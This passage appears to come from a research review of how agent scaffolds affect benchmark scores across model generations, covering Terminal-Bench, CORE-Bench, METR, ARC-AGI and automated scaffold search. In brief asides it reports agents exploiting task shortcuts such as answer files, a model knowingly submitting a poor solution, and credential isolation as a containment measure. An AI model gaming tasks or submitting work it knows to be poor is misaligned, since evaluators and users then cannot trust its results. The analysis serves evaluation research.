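| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 4.2 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 12.4 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 14.7 | 23% |

No model solved more than 55% of the tasks, so a ceiling can't explain these differences. Release date can't fully explain them either, because the mini and nano models belong to the same generation as GPT-5.4. The smallest model nearly matches the largest in Codex CLI but scores 13 points lower in Terminus 2. It may be that only the strongest model has learned to work well through a plain command line. OpenAI may also have trained the small models more narrowly in Codex, which would make Codex CLI's lead a case of scaffold dependence.

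The same scaffolds show a similar decline on Terminal-Bench. In the leaderboard data that Guo and colleagues analysed, Codex CLI led Terminus 2 by 14.4 points with GPT-5 (49.6% against 35.2%) and by 8.9 points with GPT-5.2 (62.9% against 54.0%). On the corrected version of the benchmark, its lead with GPT-5.5 was 5.2 points. The odds ratio also fell, from 1.8 to 1.4, almost entirely between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Part of the early lead may have come from speed, because *Benchmarks as Software* found that OpenAI models in Terminus 2 often ran out of time. CAIS allowed 100 minutes per task, but it is unclear whether that was enough for GPT-5.

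Claude models show no such lead in the CAIS tests. Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in Terminus 2, compared with the 51.6% Anthropic reported, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with a reported 53.4%. CAIS also hid the project history and blocked GitHub so that agents couldn't look up the official fixes, and it isn't clear that Anthropic did the same.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Codex CLI's lead has shrunk, but the spread in scores across all scaffolds has not. GPT-5.3-Codex ranges from 64.7 to 78.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 from 58.0 to 76.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 59.4 to 80.2%. The median spread is 13.6 points among the 20 models with at least three scaffolds. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score lowest with their native scaffolds, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, and highest with scaffolds from outside builders, who had reason to tune them to this benchmark. A new model therefore shows a wide spread once enough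 builders compete on it, even if one product's lead shrinks.

The spread between scaffolds doesn't shrink steadily in public results on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, either. Across the scaffolds that Guo and colleagues list, it was 12.8 points for GPT-4, 35.4 for GPT-4o and 20.4 for Gemini 3 Pro. These results come from different teams with different budgets, and some teams trained parts of their systems for the task.

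### Claude Code's lead on CORE-Bench

The best-known counterexample to shrinking gains comes from CORE-Bench Hard. In each of its 45 tasks, an agent receives a research paper's code and data and must get the code running and answer questions about the results. In *The Harness Moves the Score*, Donahue (2026) compared Claude models in Claude Code and in CORE-Agent, a scaffold from Princeton, and found that Claude Code's lead doubled from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5. The last two rows of the table come from a later, corrected version of the benchmark.

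| Tasks | Model | CORE-Agent (%) | Claude Code (%) | Claude Code's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 45 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9 | 46.7 | 17.8 |
| Original 45 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 62.2 | 24.4 |
| Original 45 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 | 35.6 |
| Corrected 39 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 89.7 | 7.6 |
| Corrected 39 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 92.3 | −7.7 |

On the original tasks, the share of failures removed also rose, from 25% to 39% to 62%, so the growth isn't an effect of scale. The growth could be partly chance. The lead grew by 17.8 points, and if scores vary between runs as much as they do on SWE-bench, the change in a lead between two models on 45 tasks has a standard deviation of about 10 points.

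Donahue also writes that Claude Code beat CORE-Agent with every Claude generation tested, but the series leaves out Opus 4.1. The *Claude Code* page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists that model at 42.2%, below the older and smaller Sonnet 4. Claude Code's lead with Opus 4.1 would fall between its leads with Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 only if Opus 4.1 had solved 18 to 24% of the tasks in CORE-Agent, less than Sonnet 4 did. That is unlikely for a stronger model, so the lead probably grew less steadily than the three models in the series suggest.

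The tasks themselves were the larger problem. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of strong agents and found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong reference answers, faulty grading and tasks that nobody could solve. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that already contained it. They fixed or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. On the corrected benchmark, Claude Code leads CORE-Agent by three tasks with Opus 4.5 and trails it by three with Opus 4.6. Neither difference is statistically significant. Opus 4.5 also ran with reasoning in Claude Code but without it in CORE-Agent, which could explain some of Claude Code's lead.

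The new results don't include Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 4.5, so nobody knows how the early part of the series would look on sound tasks. The counterexample now shows only that the lead was growing on a benchmark with many faulty tasks, and that the largest lead mostly disappeared when the tasks improved.

The scaffold still matters on CORE-Bench. With GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning, Codex CLI solved 94.9% of the corrected tasks and CORE-Agent solved 51.3%. Nadgir and colleagues traced much of CORE-Agent's weakness to how it led models to work. GPT-5.4 got its answer by looking at an image of a figure in 56% of CORE-Agent runs and 1% of Codex CLI runs. This gave the correct answer 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. Agents that found the cause of a crash and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, while those that rewrote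 the code from scratch succeeded 68% of the time. Codex CLI agents chose the direct fix in 82% of cases, compared with 49% for CORE-Agent.

For each task, Opus 4.5 succeeded with at least one scaffold, and so did GPT-5.4. Choosing the right scaffold for each task in advance would therefore have given either model a score of 100%. Some of this comes from having several attempts at each task. But Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and the same share with OpenCode, and the two results differed on 12 tasks (31%), more than twice the rate at which unchanged reruns differed in the Shandong study. In 2026, a scaffold can still cause a strong model to fail a task it is able to do.

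Donahue also argues that the gap between scaffolds is widening when all the benchmarks are pooled, but leaves open whether this holds outside coding. Across 64 pairs of leaderboard entries with the same model in different scaffolds, the median gap was 15.6 points, and a line fitted to the gaps by model release date rises 2.6 points per year. The models span about 18 months, so the line rises about 4 points, while individual gaps range from 0 to 48. Donahue gives no margin of error for the slope. Many of the pairs compare a scaffold built for the benchmark with a general-purpose one, so their gaps reflect how specialised a scaffold is more than how elaborate it is. The newest models date from late 2025.

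### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR's default scaffolds are ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop. In Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy before every step, several copies of the model propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Critics suspected that these scaffolds understate what models can do in products such as Claude Code. METR (2026) tested this with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

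METR found no significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct with Opus 4.5, or between Codex CLI and Triframe with GPT-5. To see how much the results depended on chance, it resampled its data many times and recalculated the horizons. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex CLI in 14.5%. For GPT-5, METR's own scaffold, Triframe, was therefore probably ahead, though not by enough to be sure. METR had also tried Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025 and later with Opus 4, and Codex CLI with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvement in any of these tests. For these models, the native scaffold's lead on METR's tasks was small from the start, so it had little room to shrink.

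GPT-5's result seems inconsistent with its 25-point loss outside Codex CLI on SWE-Bench Pro, but the comparison scaffolds differ. Terminus 2 offers only a command line, while Triframe is an elaborate scaffold that METR developed with reasoning models in mind. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better in Triframe than in plain ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. If those measurements hold up, GPT-5 benefited from an elaborate scaffold that OpenAI didn't build.

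METR checked several ways its test could have been unfair to the products. It raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the horizon. It also rescored answers that the grading code had rejected over stray spaces or line breaks. Other problems remained. GPT-5 in Codex CLI sometimes ended a run by offering to do more for a user who didn't exist, probably because people normally use Codex interactively. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small prompt changes could bring moderate gains, and that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, might suit Codex CLI better.

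### ARC-AGI with and without scaffolds

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, publishes puzzles meant to test how well a system handles tasks it has never seen. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it. ARC Prize tests commercial models on it without a scaffold or tools, so the model receives the puzzle and returns a grid. Builders of scaffolds can submit their systems to a separate community leaderboard, where most scores are self-reported.

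*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the 2025 competition, describes refinement loops as the year's main theme. In these loops, a program has a model propose a solution, checks it against the examples and asks for a better one. The winning entry solved 24% of the private puzzles at a compute cost of $0.20 each. Models without any scaffold have since scored much higher. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November. Even Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, reached 42.4%. The competition entries had tight limits on computation, so this comparison can't show how much a loop would add to the same model. But a loop could add at most about 4 points to GPT-6.2's score before it reached 100%.

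In March, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of the same name, a set of small games without instructions. The agent has to work out the goal and the rules by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. At first the official leaderboard allowed no custom scaffolds and gave every model the same prompt. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who build a system for a particular task. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built scaffold scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

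Entries on the community leaderboard showed the same contrast. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, a snapshot from May 2026, lists 5.2% for OpenClaw with memory and code execution, and 95.3% for a scaffold into which ARC Prize had put as much human knowledge of the games as it could. In ARC Prize's competition, a team from Tufa Labs won a prize with a light, generic scaffold around a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to better base models and image input, and reported that hand-crafted tools did harm.

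In July, OpenAI argued that the official scaffold was holding models back. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the games that the foundation keeps unpublished. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair.

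The gap was wider for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the official scaffold and 98.6% in one that keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The first run cost about $26,000 and the second about $17,000. At low effort the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The richer scaffold led by 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games and by 36 points for Astra, at maximum effort, on the unpublished ones.

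This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that stronger models gain more from context management. Both settings only let the model keep what it has already learned, without giving it advice about the games, and a stronger model learns more that is worth keeping. OpenAI also says it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so Astra may do worse in the official scaffold partly because the setup is unfamiliar. Each result comes from a single run, because ARC Prize doesn't average over several, but the gaps are far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

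ARC Prize now reports both conditions and labels them. Before readers noticed the difference, many reports compared Astra's best score, 99.9%, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different scaffolds. Astra, the newer model, scored 55 points higher than Sol in the official scaffold, and changing the scaffold added the other 37. Claude Opus 5's scores are similarly hard to compare. ARC Prize lists the model at 30.2%, while Strands Agents reports 99.95% using its own open-source agent kit. The Strands team ran that test itself, so the two figures may not cover the same games.

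### What a consistent time series would need

Most of these series break because something other than the model changed. Corrections to CORE-Bench's tasks cut one model's lead from 35.6 points to 7.6. METR moved to a larger set of tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*), so its older and newer horizons come from different tests. ARC Prize rewrote its default prompt for ARC-AGI-3 to invite models to carry notes forward (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*), so scores from before and after the change were obtained with different instructions. After a change to the tasks or the prompt, new scores belong in the same series as old ones only if the old models are rerun.

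The minimal scaffold is easy to hold fixed, but the elaborate one is harder. Tests with a frozen 2025 copy of Claude Code show how models change, while tests with a current copy also reflect changes in the product. A careful series would include both. In the Shandong study, a release one year older made no visible difference to Opus 5, which suggests that the two versions might often agree. Reasoning effort and time limits also have to stay the same, because changing the reasoning setting undid part of the decline on SWE-bench Verified.

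The tasks need to be neither so easy that models score near the maximum nor so hard that they score near zero. Testers should report the odds ratio and the share of failures removed alongside the gain in points, because the gain in points shrinks as scores approach the maximum. They could also add harder tasks over time and run every model on the whole set.

Single runs are too noisy for this purpose. Detecting a fall in the gain from 6 points to 3 would take eight runs of each setup, as calculated earlier. For five generations of models in two scaffolds, that is 80 runs, or 40,000 attempts on a 500-task benchmark. At roughly $0.40 per attempt, Opus 5.5's cost in Liu and Han's tests, the total would be about $16,000, less than ARC Prize spent on one run of Astra in its official scaffold. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so a tester has to run each one while it is still available.

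## What builders remove, what they add, and where new gains are reported

Companies that sell agents move the same product from one model to the next, so their engineers are often the first to notice when part of a scaffold stops helping. Their reports usually rest on one product, a few tasks and the engineers' own judgement. A company is also more likely to write about a removal that worked than one it had to reverse. These accounts can show that a particular product no longer needed a part, but not how much that part used to add or how often removals fail.

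### Parts that builders removed

The March 2026 account by an engineer at Anthropic describes a scaffold that builds a whole application from a request of one to four sentences. A planner turned the request into a specification, and a generator wrote the application in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and sent back any sprint that fell short. Using Claude Opus 4.5, the engineer had both this scaffold and a single agent build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games didn't respond to input. The full scaffold produced a game the engineer could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much.

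The engineer then tried to simplify the scaffold by cutting most of it at once. This gave worse results and didn't show which parts mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints but kept the planner, because without it the generator built a smaller application with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, but ran it only once, at the end. With Opus 4.5, the evaluator had caught important faults throughout the build, but Opus 4.6 could do more of the work reliably alone and needed the evaluator only for the hardest parts. The engineer reports removing the sprints only with Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.5 might have managed without them too.

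The context resets, which had kept Sonnet 4.5 from stopping too soon, were removed one model earlier, and there is clearer evidence that they were no longer needed. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, engineers ran the same scaffold on Opus 4.5 and found that the resets "had become dead weight". Automatic compaction, which OpenAI now trains its models to work with, took over handling long histories.

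Better models also led Anthropic to add parts to its scaffolding. The company used to keep login credentials in the same container where Claude's code ran. Limiting what each credential can do is one safeguard, but it assumes there are things Claude can't do with a limited credential, and that assumption weakens as Claude improves. So the company moved the credentials out of Claude's reach. It had also started with a single container because earlier models couldn't handle several, and later added a way for Claude to direct many at once. In the new design, the median wait for the first token fell by about 60%, an improvement that benchmark scores wouldn't show.

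Vercel, a web hosting company, made a more drastic cut to d0, its internal agent for turning employees' questions into database queries. Qu, in *We Removed 80% of Our Agent's Tools*, calls the original version fragile, slow and in constant need of maintenance. According to ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025), Vercel replaced 18 specialised tools with one that runs shell commands. Success rose from 80% to 100%, runs were 3.5 times as fast, and the agent used 37% fewer tokens. But Vercel compared the versions on only five queries, so the difference in success is a single query, and the savings in time and tokens are more convincing.

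Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash* explains the change by saying that models have seen so much code in training that they already know how to move through folders and search files. The company made the same change to an agent that summarises sales calls, and the cost fell from about $1.00 to $0.25 per call. The d0 agent still has some hand-built structure. It reads files that define the company's data, and Vercel gives it read-only access to the data warehouse.

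A later test suggests that Vercel's lesson has limits. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* compared an agent that searched files through the shell with one that queried a database. The gap between them narrowed considerably after the testers corrected several wrong reference answers and fixed the shell tool. The most reliable agent had both tools. It queried the database, checked the result by searching the files, and consistently reached 100%.

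The agent company Manus has also described repeated rebuilding, but this is weaker evidence of absorption than any of these removals, because a rebuild can replace a part with something equally complex.

### Parts that builders added

Other builders are adding scaffolding, often to let agents work on larger projects. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, discusses an OpenAI team that spent five months building a product, now over a million lines long, without typing any code by hand. The team's scaffolding combined fixed checks with checks made by language models.

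For *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, Zaninotto (2026) audited 246 open-source repositories and read 57 publications. Seven of the 20 repositories with the most GitHub stars date from 2026, and Zaninotto classes eleven of the 20 as collections or building blocks rather than complete agents. This shows strong demand for additions, but the audit selected self-described harnesses and repositories that contain one, so it can't show how many builders removed scaffolding instead.

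Zaninotto found few measurements of whether the additions help. The audit's leading example is a test of one model in eight scaffolds on 25 tasks. Success ranged from 68% to 88%, a difference of five tasks. If scores vary between runs as much as they do on SWE-bench, the best and worst of eight equally good scaffolds would differ by about 19 points on 25 tasks by chance.

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, measured the effect of additions over time. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, the command-line agent that Alibaba ships for its Qwen models, with the same copy of Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, for 3,500 runs. The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average, with scores ranging from 23% to 39%. There was no significant trend across releases (p = 0.23), and one of the earliest had one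 of the highest scores.

Token use per task rose 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The text sent with the first model call grew by 8%, and the model took 18% more turns, each of which resent the history so far. One update, from version 0.1.4 to 0.1.5, raised token use by 52% and left the score at 26%. It rewrote the search tools and changed how tool results reached the model. The project's automated checks all passed because they tested whether the software worked, not how well the agent solved tasks or how many tokens it used.

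Ben Sghaier and colleagues overstate how much of the fluctuation in score is due to the releases. They cite the 87.7% agreement between their two runs on task attempts, but at that rate, with 50 tasks, the best and worst of 35 identical releases would differ by about 10 points by chance. Noise could therefore account for much of the 16-point range. The study could also have missed a steady rise of a few points.

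The study's design may hide improvement because each task had a ten-minute limit, which works against releases that take more turns, and because the model stayed the same while Alibaba's engineers were presumably adapting the product to newer ones. Many of the additions also had nothing to do with fixing bugs. One update added almost 5,000 lines so that the program and the model's answers could appear in other languages. The study is good evidence that ordinary product development doesn't steadily raise benchmark scores, but weaker evidence of what an engineer could achieve by working on the score alone.

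### Agents that rewrite scaffolds

In automatic scaffold search, an agent does that engineering work. It runs the current scaffold on a set of tasks, reads the records to work out why runs failed, edits the scaffold's prompts or code, and runs the tasks again. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, and the researchers keep the best version. The model that attempts the tasks doesn't change.

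Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 as the search agent and gave it a folder with the code, scores and complete run records of every earlier candidate. In a search for text-classification scaffolds, the median candidate reached 50.0% accuracy when the agent could read the run records, 34.9% when it saw scores and summaries, and 34.6% when it saw only scores. A typical search tried about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and took a few hours.

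On Terminal-Bench 2, the search began from two existing scaffolds, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Opus 4.6, the resulting scaffold solved 76.4% of the tasks, compared with 74.7% for the hand-built Terminus-KIRA. Another hand-built scaffold, ForgeCode, has a reported score of 81.8%, but Lee, Nair and colleagues couldn't reproduce it from the public code. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the scaffold from the search solved 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the best reported alternative. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so leads of about 2 points could be due to chance.

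The search agent had also worked on the same 89 tasks that produced the final score. Lee, Nair and colleagues checked the code for task names and similar giveaways, and argued that the benchmark was too small to split. Their experiment on olympiad mathematics is a fairer test, because the search had not used the final 200 problems. The search produced a method for looking up similar solved problems, which raised average accuracy from 34.1% to 38.8% across five models, four of which were not used in the search. Average accuracy was only 1.3 points higher than with an ordinary keyword search.

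The edits that survive a search are often mundane. *Self-Harness* (2026) raised the pass rate of the open model MiniMax M2.5 from 42.2% to 53.9%. Some of its surviving edits instructed the model to create required files early and label structured content correctly, and others redirected the agent after a long stretch of tool calls. Models could plausibly learn habits like these in training, since the edits resemble the reminders in Harness-S.

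Studies disagree on whether stronger models gain less from this kind of search. *HarnessX* (2026) had Opus 4.6 rewrite scaffolds for other models and reports improvement in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the gain was 44.0 points for Qwen3.5-9B, 20.9 for GPT-5.4 and 11.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of this decline may be a ceiling effect, since a model that starts with a higher score has fewer points left to gain. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) had each model rewrite its own scaffold and reports larger gains for the stronger model in each family.

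The two results are compatible, because a strong model has fewer faults to fix but is better at fixing them. When the same model does the tasks and revises the scaffolding, the second effect can outweigh the first. GPT-5.6 Luna's runs, for example, were getting longer because compaction was deleting information it needed. Luna attributed this to repeated useless attempts and kept cutting the history further.

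### Searched scaffolds on new tasks

A scaffold that raises scores on the tasks used to design it may help only on those tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. They used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a method similar to Meta-Harness, rather than Meta-Harness itself. They started from a scaffold with only a shell and switched off the part of AHE that imports ready-made scaffolds from elsewhere.

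They first tested whether rewriting the scaffold was a better use of computation than trying again, giving each method five rounds. In one version of the test, the agent never learned whether an attempt had passed. In the other it did, and a task counts as solved in the table if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method (% solved, average of three models) | Results hidden | Results shown, best of five |
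|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 68.2 | not applicable |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Rewriting one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Rewriting the scaffold for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

In both versions, rewriting one scaffold for all tasks did worse than making five separate attempts. A single evaluation of a scaffold found by search doesn't show this, because the search has already used many attempts.

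Repeated attempts take extra computation on every new task, which the table doesn't show, while a good scaffold needs designing only once. The fairer test of a scaffold is therefore how it does on tasks that weren't used in the search. Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 more and tested it on the other 34. It scored 1.2 points higher than the starting scaffold with Opus 4.6, the same with GPT-5.4, and 1.4 points lower with GPT-5.4 mini. The average gain was zero, but with 34 tasks and two runs, the test could have missed a real average gain of up to about 6 points.

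In *HarnessCompass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed the search to prevent this kind of overfitting. They banned edits that named a task, a test or a piece of the code under repair, so each edit had to state a general rule and when to apply it. They also asked the agent what had hindered it and kept only the complaints the run record supported. They developed changes to the tools and to the written advice separately, then merged the useful ones.

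The search used GPT-5.4 and 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, again starting from a scaffold with only a shell. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues then tried the resulting scaffold, unchanged, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model they had not tuned it for.

| Model (% solved) | Tasks | Shell only | Searched scaffold | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50 used in the search | 54.0 | 66.0 | 12.0 |
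| GPT-5.4 | 450 others | 51.6 | 60.4 | 8.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 used in the search | 68.0 | 76.0 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 450 others | 70.2 | 73.6 | 3.4 |

Over all 500 tasks, Sonnet rose from 70.0% to 73.8%. That is about as much as two runs of an unchanged setup can differ, although averaging several attempts per task would make the result firmer. GPT-5.4's gain of 8.8 points on new tasks is well beyond chance. Plain AHE gained 3.1 points on the same tasks, so the restrictions seem to have helped.

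An intermediate step in their experiment shows how overfitting happens. When they added the agent's complaints to the search but did not yet handle tools and advice separately, the score on the 50 search tasks rose from 62.0% to 66.0%. Someone checking only those tasks would have kept that version, even though its score on the other 450 tasks fell from 58.4% to 55.8%.

These results may not carry over to how people use the models, because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues switched reasoning off in every run to isolate the effect of the scaffold. Reasoning may already do some of what the new tools and advice do, as the Shandong study's tests with reasoning off suggested. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no gain on new tasks when they ran their models at high reasoning effort. The two studies also used different benchmarks, so repeating the HarnessCompass comparison with reasoning on would be the most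 direct way to tell whether its gain remains.

Even a gain on new tasks can depend on how those tasks are presented. *Bad Genius* (2026) tested scaffolds found by search on SWE-Bench Pro, then changed how the tasks were presented. One method's lead over the starting scaffold fell from 8.6 to 3.8 points, or from 18 extra successes in 210 attempts to 8. A second method tested each candidate scaffold under both presentations during the search and discarded those that lost their advantage. Its lead changed by about 1 point, and its scaffold used 22% fewer tokens than the starting one.

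### Whether gains move to longer tasks

If training keeps teaching models to do what scaffolds do on short tasks, the remaining gains from scaffolds should come on longer and harder tasks. Anthropic's experience with the evaluator fits this idea, because the work that needed checking was more demanding with the newer model.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues provide the best test so far. After finding little on Terminal-Bench, they tried two sets of games. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, they compared three versions of VISTA, a strong scaffold for visual games. In the fixed version, they switched off memory updates, but the agent could still revise its approach between attempts. In the second version, the agent could also update its memory, and in the third it could also write itself new tools and instructions. Each version had 2,000 actions per game.

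| ARC-AGI-3 score | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scaffold | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Agent updates its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Agent updates memory, tools and instructions | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Both models improved by about 80% relative to the fixed scaffold, but the stronger model gained 34 points and the weaker one 17. Stronger models also gained more from context management in the tests by Fan and colleagues. The agents wrote their own tools, including one that compared successive images of the game and one that kept track of routes.

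Terminal-Bench allows a rough comparison for this method. When results were hidden, an agent that rewrote its scaffold for each task scored 2.5 points higher than one that only revised its attempts, but it scored 1.5 points lower when results were shown. The gain was therefore near zero on these command-line tasks and large on the games.

The two differ in more than length. The games also give detailed feedback after each step, have unfamiliar rules, and leave far more room for improvement, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues credit all three. They also ran five games from the EdgeBench benchmark, giving each agent 12 hours. Rewriting the scaffold raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Those gains are much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3 despite the long runs, so length alone doesn't predict how much a scaffold adds. Larger scaffolds also didn't help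 in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of 20 coding requests, though each request began a new conversation.

The gains on ARC-AGI-3 may also be short-lived. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on the same 25 games with Claude Opus 5, which would leave no room for rewriting to raise the score. Wang, Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that could make progress on the games without mastering them, and gains in points are largest for such models.

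### Large projects without a control

OpenAI's million-line product was a far longer job than any of these benchmark tasks. It shows that agents can do such a job inside a large scaffold, but measuring how much the scaffold added would require a second attempt at the same product in a minimal one.

A team of agents could also share the work of writing a long mathematical proof for a computer to check. The coordinating software would have to divide the proof into smaller statements, assign them to agents, check the results and combine the parts that pass. Proof-checking languages such as Lean make the division unusually easy, because one agent can state a lemma, leave its proof blank and rely on it elsewhere while another agent proves it. The checker rejects any faulty proof, so nobody has to review each one by hand, but people still have to make sure that the definitions and the final statement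 mean what they should. Most software projects lack such a strict check, so teams of agents may do less well on them.

A finished proof wouldn't show how much the coordination added unless a single agent also attempted the same proof. Coordination might only make the work faster. For example, if 30 agents finished in 10 days, one agent working at the same pace would need about 10 months. But a single agent might lose track of the proof long before the end, in which case coordination would let the model do something it couldn't do alone. Human direction can also contribute, and the finished proof wouldn't show how much.

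A full control would be slow and expensive, but researchers could run a partial one quickly and cheaply on a single chapter of a proof. They would give one agent and a coordinated team the same total number of tokens and count the lemmas each completes. Repeating this with longer and longer chapters would also show whether the team's advantage grows with the size of the task.

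## Where capability lies if scaffolding gains shrink, and if they persist

A better scaffold can raise a score by letting the model show what it could already do, or by doing part of the work for it. The difference matters for deciding what to test before a release, what a rule should cover, and who is responsible when an agent does harm.

A scaffolding gain can be interpreted in three ways. On the exposure reading, the model's weights already hold the ability and the scaffold only reveals it. On the pair reading, the ability belongs to the model and scaffold together. On the addition reading, the scaffold adds ability from outside the model.

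Swapping models and scaffolds helps to show where a capability lies. If it lies in the model's weights, it should appear in every scaffold that doesn't interfere with it. If the scaffold supplies it, a weaker model should do about as well in the same scaffold. If it depends on the particular combination, the gain should disappear when either the model or the scaffold changes.

### Format errors and borrowed plans

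Some gains clearly expose ability the model already had. GLM 5.1's score on *Claw-SWE-Bench* rose from 19.3% to 71.2% with a better adapter, which contained no information about the bugs. A customer who has only the first adapter gets an agent that scores about 19%, so judging the model and adapter as a pair gives the right estimate for that customer. A safety tester who wants to know what a determined user could get out of GLM should use the higher figure.

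Wrong habits are a harder case. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model that failed most tasks in a call format missing from its training runs, until it practised that format. Most of the skill was therefore already in the weights, but it took more training to bring it out. A tester who could change only the prompt and tools might have missed it.

When a stronger model writes the plan, part of the gain can come from that model's capability. Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 15 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned its repairs, but only about 5 when it used its own plans. Roughly 10 of the 15 points therefore came from Sonnet's exploration of the code and its choice of repair, and they don't measure what Qwen can do alone.

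### When a strong model writes the scaffold

A stronger model can also do its share of the work in advance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a strong "builder" model wrote a scaffold for a weaker "target" model, usually GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks were 3,900 questions from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. A typical question asks where a character will look for an object that somebody moved while the character was away.

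The builder received 195 of the questions with their answers, a set of instructions and a script for calling the target. It could write anything, including prompts, checks and programs that work out the answers themselves. It typically tested its scaffold on the 195 questions five times, revising it after each test. Qian and colleagues then ran the finished scaffold on the full set. That set seems to include the 195 practice questions, but they make up only 5% of it, too few to explain the gains.

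| Scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (plain prompt) | 48.8 |
| Built by GPT-5.4-mini itself, average of 6 runs | 68.1 |
| Average of all 57 runs | 76.3 |
| Built by Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning effort, average of 6 runs | 85.6 |
| Built by GPT-5.5, average of 6 runs | 87.5 |
| Best single run (built by GPT-5.5) | 91.2 |
| UserHarness, designed by people | 93.9 |

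All 57 runs beat the plain prompt, and many beat the larger GPT-5.4, which scored 61.9% with a plain prompt. Every scaffold also forced the target's answer into a readable format, which reveals the target's existing ability but doesn't increase it.

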